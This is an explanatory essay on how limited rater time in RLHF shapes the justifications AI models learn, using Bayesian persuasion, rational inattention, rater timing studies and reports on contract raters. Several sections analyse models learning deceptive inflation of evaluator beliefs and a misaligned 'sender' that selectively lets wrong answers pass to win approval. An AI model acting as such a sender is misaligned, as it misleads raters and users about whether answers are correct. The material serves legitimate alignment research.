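# Rationally inattentive raters: how limited annotation time shapes the justifications AI models learn to give

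## Comparing answers as a persuasion problem

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments. For a language model, a person called a rater usually reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and developers then adjust the model to give more answers of the kind raters pick. Raters have limited time, and many answers take far longer to check than to read. A model trained on their choices therefore learns, in part, what convinced them. That depends on an answer's justification, meaning the reasons, evidence and tone that make it look correct. Two theories from economics bear on which justifications raters will prefer. Bayesian persuasion describes how an interested party selects what a decision-maker gets to see, and rational inattention describes how people decide what to take in when they cannot take in everything.

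Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method (RLHF) into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model to predict them. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. RLHF is no longer the only method used at this stage of training. Lambert places it beside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks where a program can check the answer. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, give mathematics, logical reasoning and competitive programming as examples, and note that human feedback still matters where nobody can easily verify a response, as with the pacing of a story. Asking people to compare answers is also practical. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning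 from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same main title as Lambert's book, note that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

### From a choice to a reward

Wang and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA collected more than 40,000 comparisons, using a procedure that gives a fair picture of a rater's job. Each rater saw a conversation and two candidate answers from different models. The rater chose one of six verdicts, running from "Response 1 is much better" to the reverse, or declared neither answer valid, and explained the choice in a sentence or two. Raters could search the web to check a claim but could not use a language model. The average answer was about 1,700 characters long and the conversation before it about 2,600, so a typical comparison meant reading about a thousand words before checking any claims.

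Three to five raters judged each pair independently. The researchers kept the three closest verdicts and dropped the pair if even those differed widely. Agreement in the finished dataset is high (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), partly because the researchers removed outliers. Three raters can also agree on an answer that merely looks right.

The verdict also contains less information than the judgment behind it. Liu and colleagues give a real example in which someone asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions change, and suggests checking the latest sources. The rater preferred the longer answer, which was correct and also sounded careful, but the label does not show which of these qualities led to the choice.

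To turn such labels into a reward, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every answer a score r and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1 and e^−1 is about 0.37, so the formula gives 1/1.37, or 0.73. The model therefore predicts that 73 raters in 100 will pick A. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, so comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Fitting the model means searching for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If raters pick A three times in four, the best-fitting difference is about 1.1, and if they split evenly it is zero. In practice, the reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single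 number, so it can score answers that no rater has seen.

The language model then trains against those scores. Liu and colleagues write the objective as

maximise E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a question, y an answer, π the model in training and π_ref the model it started from. The KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) term measures how far the new model's answers have drifted from the old one's, and τ sets how heavily to penalize that drift. The penalty limits how much the model can exploit flaws in the reward, but it doesn't steer the model towards the truth. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, learn from the same comparisons without a separate reward model.

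Correctness enters this procedure only through the raters' choices. Lambert describes the reward signal as "at best a proxy objective". Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, identifies one source of the gap between the proxy and the true objective: the Bradley–Terry assumption that a label is a noisy but direct measurement of quality. When raters split evenly between two answers, the fitted model scores them equally. The answers may be equally good, or one may be much worse in a way that takes more attention to notice than any rater gave. Xing distinguishes these two kinds of hard comparison, but a standard reward model cannot. A wrong answer that persuades half the raters therefore gets the same score as its correct rival. If it persuades 73 in 100, it scores about one point higher, and training favours it.

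### How a model comes to act as a sender

In the economics of persuasion, a sender controls what information reaches a receiver, who then makes a decision that matters to both. Here the rater is the receiver, and the AI model comes to act as the sender through training. Training makes a style of justification more likely if raters approved of it, whatever the reason. After enough rounds, the model produces justifications much as if it had chosen them to win approval, even if neither the developers nor the model planned this.

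*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) is a theoretical paper on RLHF with evaluators who see only part of what happened. In its deliberately simple examples, an agent carries out tasks in a user's terminal and the human evaluator sees only a log file. Under some conditions, training favours behaviour whose log leads the evaluator to overestimate how well the work went, which the paper calls deceptive inflation. Under other conditions, the evaluator would underestimate the agent without verbose logs, so training favours producing them even though she would rather not see them. The paper calls this overjustification. Even in these simple cases, training for approval can therefore lead to too much justification as well as to concealment.

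*The Compliance Gap* (2026) goes further and equates RLHF with persuasion. It argues that RLHF shapes a model's text into a persuasive signal, because training maximises a reward that rises with the user's belief that the model has complied. This interpretation of the training objective does not establish that raters respond the way the receivers in the theory do.

A sender is aligned if it gains when the rater decides correctly, and misaligned if it gains from approval whether or not the answer is correct. A reward fitted to approval alone resembles the misaligned sender's payoff where raters can be fooled and the aligned sender's payoff where they cannot.

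### Persuasion when attention is free

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, asked whether a sender can gain by persuading a fully rational receiver who knows exactly what the sender is doing. Their example is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants just verdicts. The prosecutor decides what investigation to run and must by law report its full outcome. He cannot lie, but he can still get more convictions by choosing which tests to order.

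The same numbers can describe a rater. Suppose an answer is correct with probability 0.3. The rater gains 1 by approving a correct answer, loses 1 by approving a wrong one and gets 0 by rejecting. (Rejecting can represent picking a safe rival answer, so this is still a comparison.) If she believes the answer is correct with probability μ, her expected gain from approving is μ − (1 − μ) = 2μ − 1, so she approves when μ is at least one half. Her default, the choice she leans to before seeing any evidence, is to reject.

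A misaligned sender that controls how much the justification reveals should let every correct answer pass as sound, since raising doubts about those would only lose approvals. It should also let a share q of the wrong answers pass and leave a visible flaw in the rest. When the rater sees an answer that passes, her belief that it is correct is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q) by Bayes's rule. This is at least one half as long as q is no more than 3/7, so the sender does best by passing exactly 3/7 of the wrong answers. Out of 1,000 answers, 300 are correct and pass, 300 are wrong and pass, and 400 are wrong and visibly flawed.

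| What the rater learns | Approved, of 1,000 | Wrong among those | Rater's total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether each answer is correct | 300 | 0 | +300 |
| What the best misaligned sender discloses | 600 | 300 | 0 |

The rater approves 60% of the answers, although she knows that only 30% are correct and that the sender designed the evidence to win her over. She makes no error of reasoning. Bayes's rule requires only that her beliefs average out to the prior, and they do: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the pattern is general for a sender like this one. When the receiver takes the action the sender likes least, she is certain it is right, and when she takes the action it wants, she is exactly on the fence. (They assume that a receiver on the fence goes the sender's way. A sender who doubted that could pass slightly fewer than 3/7.)

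In the last column, though, the 300 good approvals and the 300 bad ones cancel out, so the rater ends up exactly where she would have been had she rejected everything unread. The sender has taken the whole benefit of the information. If reading takes no effort, the rater is no worse off for doing it, but if it takes any effort at all, she does better not to read, and the sender's scheme fails.

The formula also implies that a more accurate model can get more wrong answers approved. For any prior p below one half, the sender can win approval for a share 2p of all answers, and half of those approved answers are wrong. If a model improves from 30% to 40% correct, its approvals can therefore rise from 600 to 800 per 1,000 answers, and its approved errors from 300 to 400. Once p reaches one half, the rater approves by default, and a misaligned sender has nothing to gain by disclosing anything.

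Kamenica and Gentzkow's setup still applies when a language model cannot tell which of its answers are wrong, as is often the case. They define the state of the world as the most informative thing the sender could find out, so "correct" in the example can mean correct given the model's information. Both the model and the rater miss any other errors.

### Attention as the scarce resource

The free-attention model leaves out the limits on attention that Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, described in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971). He wrote that a "wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". The economist Christopher Sims gave this idea a mathematical form in papers of 1998 and 2003. *Implications of rational inattention* (2003) assumes that people observe the world through a channel of limited capacity, which restricts how much information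 can affect their actions. Sims wanted to explain why people react slowly and unevenly to economic news that is freely available.

The theory that grew out of this, rational inattention, holds that people choose how much information to process by weighing its value for the decision against the effort of processing it. In their review of the field, *Rational Inattention*, Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) stress that people also choose what kind of information to process. Someone with limited attention will make mistakes, but she can influence which ones. A rater might read the conclusion of a proof closely and skim the algebra, or do the reverse, depending on where she expects an error to matter.

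The usual measure of information processed is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. In the running example, the rater starts with 0.88 bits of uncertainty about whether an answer is correct (less than 1 because she already leans towards "wrong"). A visible flaw removes all of it. A pass leaves her at fifty-fifty, which is a full bit, so she is less sure than when she began. Averaged over the 400 flawed and 600 passing answers, 0.60 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information between correctness and what she sees is 0.28 bits. The misaligned sender has arranged for her to learn roughly a third of the available information, but none of it helps her, so mutual information does not measure how much a reader benefits from what she learns.

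Economists model limited attention in two ways. Many models apply a penalty for each bit of information processed, so a reader can always process more if the decision is worth it. Sims (2003), as Maćkowiak and colleagues point out, instead set a fixed limit on the number of bits. A rater who has reached that limit cannot take more care, even when the decision warrants it.

Sims (2006) warned in *Rational Inattention* that bits don't measure how hard information is to obtain. A clinical trial of a new drug and a glance outside to check for rain may each settle a fifty-fifty question, and so yield one bit, but the trial takes far more effort. He wanted to separate the effort of absorbing available information from the effort of investigating. Raters absorb information when they read an argument, but running the code or tracing a citation is closer to investigating. A model of rater effort that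 counts only reading will therefore understate the effort of verification.

### Commitment, and raters who do not know the model's habits

The sender's 60% depends on its being committed to its rule. Without that commitment, the sender would also prefer to pass the wrong answers that the rule says to leave visibly flawed. A rater who expects this will learn nothing from a pass, so her belief will stay at 0.3 and she will reject everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow rule this out by assuming that the sender fixes a way of disclosing before it knows the case in hand and cannot depart from it afterwards, and that the receiver knows the rule. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), which applies the theory to language models as persuaders, defines the rule formally as a map from each state of the world to a set of probabilities over signals. Medical journals enforce a similar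 commitment when they require researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients, and a school makes one when it announces a coarse grading policy.

A trained model meets half of this assumption fairly well. Once training ends, its weights fix the probability of each possible answer to a given question, so the model cannot deviate later. This is true even if it reasons before answering, because training has also fixed how it reasons.

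Bayesian persuasion describes raters only in part. Kamenica (2019), surveying the field, confines it to decision-makers who understand how the information reaching them is generated. The raters in HelpSteer3-Preference read answers from 17 different models, two at a time, so they have little chance to learn how often a confident proof from any one model is wrong. The model also keeps changing during RLHF. Worse, the order of moves is reversed. In the theory, the receiver learns the sender's rule and then responds to it, whereas in basic RLHF, developers record raters' responses, fit a reward model to that fixed record, and then train the language model against the reward model.

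A rater who takes every sound-looking answer at face value gives the sender no reason to expose bad answers. All 1,000 answers pass, she approves all of them, and her payoff is 300 − 700, a loss of 400. A rater who distrusts everything approves none. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender who can commit does at least as well as it could in any other communication game, which makes 60% an upper limit for senders without commitment. The proof assumes a receiver who reasons correctly about the sender, so with real raters 60% is only a benchmark.

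Commitment can also be partial. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, the announced rule holds with some known probability, and otherwise the sender picks whatever message it likes after seeing the facts. In the rater's case, if the rule holds with probability c, at least a share 1 − c of the wrong answers will pass, and the rater follows the sender's message only while that share is at most 3/7. The sender keeps its full 60% as long as c is at least 4/7, and below that it gets nothing. Even aligned senders can have a credibility problem of this kind. Bloedel and Segal (2019), in *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, find that when attention takes effort, a sender who shares the receiver's goals will still exaggerate unless something commits it to a rule.

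### Three views of the rater

Real raters fall short of the ideal receiver, and what their approval rewards depends on how they fall short. They may check an answer only when the decision seems worth the effort. They may instead work under a time limit that caps how much they can process per comparison, whatever the stakes, in which case higher pay for accuracy would not lead to more checking. Or they may barely process the content and judge by cues they take as signs of quality, such as a confident tone or length. A common conjecture says that time pressure teaches models to make brief, confident claims that a rater can find plausible within seconds, and to leave out detail that would settle whether the answer is correct but takes time to check. Whether it does may depend on the type of rater, because the three types need not reward the same justification, and length in particular could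 count for an answer or against it.

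## How much time raters have

The conjecture about brief, confident claims depends on raters deciding quickly. Their speed varies largely with what they are comparing. People take about seven seconds to choose between two short video clips and about seven minutes to choose between two long written answers. A rater comparing written answers therefore usually has minutes in total, though she may have only seconds for each claim she could check.

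### Measured times

The fastest judgments come from robotics. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024), 20 people trained simulated robots by choosing between pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight people decided which of two captions better described a photograph.

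Other studies timed people working with longer texts. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) had workers compare summaries of book passages. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) had annotators compare two long answers to a difficult question about a document. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 51 practising lawyers to evaluate legal work written by an AI model, such as counterarguments to a brief.

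| What people compared | Time per comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Two robot clips | About 7 seconds (8.7 comparisons a minute) | White and colleagues |
| Two captions for one photograph | 9.5 seconds | Minni and colleagues |
| Two summaries of a book passage | 1.5 minutes, after 2.5 minutes reading the passage | Wu and colleagues |
| Two pieces of legal work | 1.9 minutes (median) | Yang and colleagues |
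| Two long answers about a document | 419 seconds, or about 7 minutes | CH-Wang and colleagues |

Someone who has watched both robot clips has seen all the evidence, so a choice made in seven seconds need not be careless. But whether an answer about a drug dose is correct depends on facts outside the text. Times for clips and captions are therefore a poor guide to how long it takes to judge an answer well.

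Some of the figures for longer texts are low because people read a text once and used it for several comparisons. Wu and colleagues usually asked for three comparisons per passage, so the 2.5 minutes of reading were spread across all three. Each comparison took about 1.8 minutes, including its share of the reading, whereas a single comparison would have taken about four. The lawyers also judged three pairs drawn from the same three documents, so they had nothing new to read for the third pair.

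### Reading before checking

At 240 words a minute, an assumed speed for ordinary prose, a rater would take about 3.5 minutes to read a 50-word prompt and two 400-word answers (850 words). The comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference, at roughly a thousand words each, would take a little over four minutes. These times cover reading everything once, and looking up a source, running code or rereading a difficult step would add to them.

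Real raters may read more slowly. Wu and colleagues' passages were typically around 600 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or perhaps 450 words, and each took 2.5 minutes to read. At that speed, about 180 words a minute, the 850-word comparison takes 4.7 minutes.

CH-Wang and colleagues measured 419 seconds per comparison, after discarding outliers to reduce the effect of breaks. That is consistent with careful reading and some thought. Asking annotators to also highlight the passages they liked and disliked added only 36 seconds. Even with this much time, the annotators agreed only moderately on which answer was better (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Some of that disagreement may reflect differences in taste, which more time would not remove.

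The lawyers were much faster. At 1.9 minutes per comparison, a person reading 240 words a minute would have time over three comparisons to read about 460 words of each document. A detailed chart of a witness's statements can easily be longer than that, so many of the lawyers probably skimmed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the speed may partly reflect shortcuts such as favouring the longer document.

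Yet the lawyers had plenty of time. Yang and colleagues encouraged them to spend no more than 20 minutes on each evaluation, and the typical comparison took less than two minutes. Their quick choices were still informative. They picked the version written to be better 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the lawyers rarely came close to the limit, it cannot explain why they worked so fast, and a longer limit might not have made them more careful.

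### Timers in contract work

Professional raters describe tighter time limits. Google uses thousands of them through contractors such as GlobalLogic. The Guardian's *How thousands of ‘overworked, underpaid’ humans train Google’s AI to seem smart*, published in September 2025, reports that Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer from Texas, had dozens of tasks a day, with 10 minutes for each.

Another rater in the same investigation worked on several versions of Google's Gemini models. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces the article, including her account. Six months into the job, her time limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15. In those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each, sometimes more. Ten raters told the Guardian that they faced increasingly tight deadlines.

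Halving a timer cuts checking time by more than half, because reading takes as long as before. Suppose this rater's task contained two responses totaling 1,000 words, which take about 4.2 minutes to read. That leaves 25.8 minutes for checking under the old timer and 10.8 under the new one, a fall of 58%. If each response makes 20 factual claims, she now has 16 seconds for each claim instead of 39. That may be enough to judge whether a claim sounds right, but it is seldom enough to find a source and read it. She could still choose two or three important claims and check those properly.

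In 2023 Bloomberg reported limits much shorter than 15 minutes. Documents it obtained gave Google's contract raters as little as three minutes to audit an answer, according to a passage quoted in OSNews' *Google’s AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they’re overworked, underpaid*. At 240 words a minute, a rater could read a 50-word prompt and one 400-word answer in that time, with about a minute left, but could not finish a second answer of the same length.

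Google's guidelines, quoted in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, also told raters in some cases to rely on what they already knew or on a quick web search, adding, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." One training example concerned doses of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. A rater following those guidelines had little reason to check a dose against a medical source, even if she had an hour to do it.

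A Google spokesperson told the Guardian that quality raters help the company measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models", according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*. If so, the timers the Guardian described apply to evaluation and not directly to training. Evaluation can still affect a model indirectly, for instance if developers release whichever version raters score higher.

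There is no public figure for how long raters spend on each comparison in the current training pipelines of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or for what share of these companies' training labels comes from work with a time limit. The workforce is large. According to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, the contracting company Mercor, whose clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, hired more than 30,000 people in 2025. The workers who have spoken to reporters are a small part of this workforce, and those with complaints may be more willing to talk. Their accounts are good evidence that short timers exist, but don't show how common they are.

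### Where the pressure comes from

A timer can stop a rater from finishing a task. In *digital boss*, Salomons (2026) describes his own AI training work. If he ran over the expected time, the software timed out and gave the task to someone else. He called this "a crazy reverse incentive" for work that needed accuracy. Under a hard timer, a rater cannot use the minutes saved on an easy comparison for a difficult one.

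A target handling time is more flexible, because the employer judges workers against an expected time per task but doesn't necessarily cut them off when they exceed it. Salomons' employer used timers and also calculated performance measures from the time he spent. If such a measure depends on a worker's average over a shift, she can hurry through easy comparisons to spend longer on a slow one, as long as her total time for the shift stays within the target.

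Paying raters per comparison gives them a reason to hurry even when no one times them. Suppose a rater earns $6 per comparison and normally takes six minutes. If she spends another six minutes checking a citation, she gives up the $6 she could have earned from the next comparison. Hourly pay removes this incentive, and Wu and colleagues paid their workers by the hour. But hourly workers can still face timers, as GlobalLogic's raters do. Futurism reports that they earn $16 to $21 an hour.

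Some projects tie pay to a time limit. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes Victoria, a freelance communications expert hired to work for a leading AI laboratory. The client sharply reduced the time for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. The project's workforce also tripled, which increased competition for work. A rater who can lose a whole task's pay by running a minute over has reason to stop checking well before the limit.

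A rater may also just want to finish. Someone who volunteers a preference while using a chatbot isn't employed to do it and gains little by reading both answers closely. The closest case with measured times is the eleven lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study who volunteered through their firms' pro bono programmes, but the median of 1.9 minutes combines their times with those of 40 lawyers recruited through a data company.

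Paid raters can lose interest too. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* quotes one contractor who admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst output. Random choices weaken the recorded preference without favouring any kind of justification. If 73% of attentive raters prefer an answer and a fifth of all raters choose at random, the recorded share falls to about 68%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in scores shrinks from about 1 to about 0.8.

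Employers have some safeguards against rushed work. Mint reports that Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to make sure that they work the hours they bill. According to International Business Times, reviewers on OpenAI projects treat unusually fast work as a possible sign that a contractor used AI. These measures may deter contractors from rushing, but time records don't show whether someone read the answers carefully.

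In the economic models, a hard timer corresponds to a capacity limit like the one Sims assumed. Piece pay and impatience set no fixed limit, but they discourage each additional bit of attention. Raters paid by the piece or by the hour earn no more for being right unless the employer also rewards accuracy.

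## First view: raters ration attention by its cost

A rater paid by the comparison earns less per hour the longer she spends checking, so she has to decide which checks are worth the time. The first view assumes that she decides this well. She checks a claim when a mistake would matter and would be quick enough to find, and otherwise relies on what she already believes. This view is attractive partly because it leads to the Bradley–Terry formula, which developers already use to turn raters' choices into rewards.

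### The rater's problem

Suppose a rater must pick one of two answers, A and B. Before she reads them, she doesn't know facts such as whether a cited paper exists or whether the fourth step of a proof holds. A state, ω, is a full set of such facts, and μ(ω) is the probability she gives it before reading. The chance that she picks A in state ω is π(A|ω), and her overall chance of picking A, averaged over all states weighted by μ, is π̄(A). If the two are equal in every state, her choice doesn't depend on the facts. The more they differ, the more she must have learned.

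She chooses these probabilities to

maximise E[u] − κ · I

Here u is her payoff from the choice. It covers whatever makes her care about being right, such as a bonus, an audit or her conscience. I is the mutual information between the state and her choice, and κ is the attention cost per unit of it. Written out,

I = Σ μ(ω) π(a|ω) log[π(a|ω) / π̄(a)]

where the sum runs over both answers and all states. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

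*Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) solved this problem for any number of options, without assuming anything about which details people look at. The paper also shows that if a rater learns by asking yes-or-no questions (does this paper exist? does it report this figure?) and each takes the same effort, her total cost is proportional to the number of questions she expects to ask. We only need to count the information in her choice, because a rater who spends attention optimally never learns anything that wouldn't affect what she picks.

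### Deriving the choice rule

The solution follows from asking whether the rater could gain by a small change. Take one state ω and move a sliver of probability, d, from picking B to picking A. Her expected payoff changes by

μ(ω) · [u(A, ω) − u(B, ω)] · d

and the information she needs changes by

μ(ω) · [log(π(A|ω)/π̄(A)) − log(π(B|ω)/π̄(B))] · d

At the optimum she can't gain by moving probability in either direction, so the first amount must equal κ times the second. Dividing both by μ(ω), d and κ, and moving the overall probabilities to the other side, gives

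log[π(A|ω)/π(B|ω)] = log[π̄(A)/π̄(B)] + (1/κ) · [u(A, ω) − u(B, ω)]

or, in words,

log odds = default + β × quality gap, with β = 1/κ

The log odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of her chance of picking A to her chance of picking B. They are zero for an even split and 1 for about a 73% chance of picking A. The attention multiplier β scales the true gap, shrinking it when attention takes a lot of effort and magnifying it when attention takes little. The rule assumes that she picks each answer at least sometimes. If no amount of reading is worth the effort, she always takes her default.

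When the two answers look alike before the rater reads them, the default is zero and the rule becomes the Bradley–Terry formula. If κ is also the same for every comparison, the fitted scores are the true qualities divided by κ. Dividing by κ keeps the answers in the right order, so this kind of inattention doesn't distort the ranking.

The default is not a fixed taste. It depends on what the rater expects and on how much attention costs. Take the running example, in which 30% of answers are correct and each approval gains or loses the rater 1. Suppose that she examines the answers herself, with no sender choosing what she sees. The choice rule then gives these results for 1,000 answers:

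| Attention cost κ | Default (log odds of approving) | Correct answers approved, of 300 | Wrong answers approved, of 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No effect | 300 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1.17 | 209 | 28 |
| 1 | −2.63 | 49 | 18 |
| Above 1.18 | Always rejects | 0 | 0 |

As attention takes more effort, she approves fewer correct answers. She approves more wrong answers at first, because she checks less thoroughly, and then fewer as she goes back to rejecting almost everything. The share of her approvals that are wrong rises from 12% at κ = 0.5 to 27% at κ = 1. A rater who has to choose between two similar-looking answers can't fall back on rejection, and her choices move towards an even split.

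Only the size of the payoffs relative to κ matters, so doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving κ. A rater at κ = 1 who came to care twice as much would approve 209 correct answers instead of 49. Whether real raters respond to stakes this way is an empirical question. A rater with a fixed capacity limit would not. But Matějka and McKay point out that her choices within a single problem follow the same formula, with κ replaced by the value to her of a little more capacity. We therefore can't tell from choices made under one set of stakes whether a rater faces a cost or a limit.

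The theory predicts that adding an option can make a rater who rations attention choose an existing option more often. This could never happen if her inconsistency came from random changes in taste. For example, a rater might usually pick answer A over answer B without reading much. If she is then given a button for reporting A as dangerous, with a large reward for using it correctly and a large penalty for using it wrongly, she has a reason to read both answers closely, and she will sometimes find that B is better.

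Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, tested this in the laboratory. Participants saw red and blue balls on a screen and chose between actions whose payoffs depended on how many were red. They had no time limit and could have counted every ball, but generally did not. Adding an option made an existing one more popular, broadly as the theory predicts. A second experiment varied the reward for a correct choice, and the behavior of 81% of participants was consistent with weighing the benefit of attention against some cost. These results support the general idea that people ration attention, though the task involved counting balls rather than judging arguments.

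### Close and hidden comparisons

The attention cost, κ, may differ greatly between comparisons. Suppose A is better than B by 2, but the difference lies deep in a long derivation, so κ is 8. With no default, the log odds of picking A are 2/8 = 0.25. Now suppose A is better by only 0.25, but the difference is obvious and κ is 1. The log odds are again 0.25, so in both cases the chance of picking A is 1 / (1 + e^−0.25), or 56%.

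Xing describes the first comparison as hard because the difference in quality is hidden, and the second as hard because the difference is small. The Bradley–Terry model gives both pairs a score difference of 0.25, which is correct for the close pair but only an eighth of the true difference for the hidden one. Training on these scores would push the AI model away from a serious hidden error no more strongly than from a trivial visible flaw.

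### When no set of scores fits

Uneven attention can also make raters' choices inconsistent with any set of scores. If A's score is 1 above B's and B's is 1 above C's, then A's must be 2 above C's, so the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A should add up to zero. Xing proves that this cycle test is exact, meaning that scores that reproduce the choices exist if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every loop. Choices with no default pass the test if β is the same for every pair, because it then multiplies every score gap equally, but they generally fail if β varies from pair to pair.

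Developers can fit a Bradley–Terry model anyway, but Xing gives an example in which it ranks the answers wrongly even though most raters pick the better answer in each pair. The true qualities of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, raters have no default, and they compare each pair equally often. In Xing's algebra, the log odds are ε, ε and 5ε. The table uses ε = 0.4.

| Comparison | True gap | β | Log odds | Raters who pick the better answer | Share the fitted model predicts |
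|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

The log odds around the loop add up to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0, so no scores can fit exactly. The closest fit gives A a score of about 0.98, B about 1.11 and C zero, which puts B above A.

With 100 raters per pair, A beats B 60 times and C 60 times, for 120 wins, while B beats A 40 times and C 88 times, for 128 wins. When every pair appears equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their total wins, so it ranks B above A. This could happen if A used an unfamiliar method that was hard to compare with anything, while B and C shared a layout that made C's mistake easy to spot. The model in training would then learn to prefer B, even though most raters who compared A and B directly chose A.

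This exact failure requires comparisons among at least three answers to the same question. HelpSteer3-Preference raters saw only two answers to each conversation, so the dataset can't be tested for loops. Uneven attention might still distort a reward model's scores, because the model generalises from one question to another, but Xing leaves that extension to future work.

Raters' choices can pass the cycle test even when the fitted scores are wrong. Suppose raters lean towards concise answers by the same amount whatever else is on the screen. This adds a constant to the score of every concise answer, but the log odds still sum to zero. If the constant is 0.5 and β is 0.25, a detailed answer has to be better by more than 2 before most raters pick it. The fitted scores reproduce these choices perfectly, so they reward brevity too.

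### What labels cannot separate

A developer might hope to estimate attention and defaults along with quality, and then correct for them. Xing shows that choices alone don't allow this. Suppose that 73% of raters pick A, so that the log odds are 1. Any combination in which the default plus β times the gap equals 1 explains the vote equally well:

| Possible explanation | Quality gap (A minus B) | β | Default towards A |
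|---|---|---|---|
| A is better and the difference is clear | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A is much better but the difference is hard to see | 4 | 0.25 | 0 |
| The answers are equally good and raters lean towards A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A is worse and raters lean strongly towards A | −1 | 1 | 2 |

The same holds for whole datasets. For any quality scores at all, there are defaults that reproduce the choices exactly. Ruling out defaults helps only a little. Any scores that agree with the majority on every pair will still fit, given suitable values of β. More labels would measure the 73% more precisely, and a larger reward model might predict it better for new answers, but neither would show which row of the table is true. Developers need some other evidence, or a justified assumption about attention or defaults. (Response times may be one source, as Xing found in a separate study of visual judgments.)

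Even when attention is known and there is no default, hidden differences take many labels to detect. Suppose that A and B differ by δ and the only question is which is better. Xing proves that to keep the chance of a wrong verdict at or below α, the number of labels n must satisfy

n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

With β × δ = 0.25 and an allowed error of 5%, the formula gives 4 × 0.81 / 0.0625, or about 52 labels. This is the minimum for any method, and a simple majority vote would need roughly 170. HelpSteer3-Preference had at most five raters per pair. If each of five raters had a 56% chance of picking the better answer, the majority would be right only 62% of the time.

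Attention enters the bound as a square, so halving β quadruples the minimum number of labels. In the hidden comparison above, where the gap is 2 and κ is 8, a lower attention cost would greatly reduce the labelling needed. At κ = 1, each rater would be right 88% of the time, and a majority of three would be right 96% of the time. Reward models pool evidence from similar comparisons, so developers don't need 52 labels for every pair. But Xing finds the same dependence on the square of attention when the task is to pick the right reward function from many candidates.

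A common way of choosing what to label next makes this worse. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label is most informative about the score difference when raters are evenly split, so a developer may send such pairs out for more votes. If the split is even because almost nobody noticed the difference, the extra votes will be nearly random. If raters lean the wrong way, more votes make the error look more certain. For example, when β × gap is 0.25 and the default is −0.5, only 44% of raters pick the better answer, so a large enough sample will favor the worse one.

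### A test on Chatbot Arena votes

Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. The data covered 57,477 comparisons among 64 models. After dropping ties and keeping pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes, Xing had one connected set of 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Xing applied the cycle test to models rather than individual answers, to check whether one score per model can explain how often each beats the others.

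Random variation in votes makes some loops fail to sum to zero even when perfect scores exist. Xing therefore fitted a Bradley–Terry model, used it to simulate the votes 2,000 times, and measured the cyclic share each time. This is the share of the variation in log odds that no scores could reproduce. It averaged 2.5% across the simulations and was below 3.5% in 95% of them. In the real votes it was 4.2% (p = 0.008), so a single score per model does not fully explain them.

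The misfit is small, with the best scores losing 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, or perhaps 0.0013 after a rough correction for noise. Xing's theory predicts a similar loss of 0.0038 bits from the size of the cyclic component, but it would predict the same loss whatever caused the cycles.

Uneven attention is only one possible cause. Xing acknowledges that combining votes from many prompts and many people could produce the same pattern. One model might beat another mainly on coding questions and lose to a third mainly on poetry, even if every voter paid full attention. The analysis also covers only the pairs of models that the website compared often.

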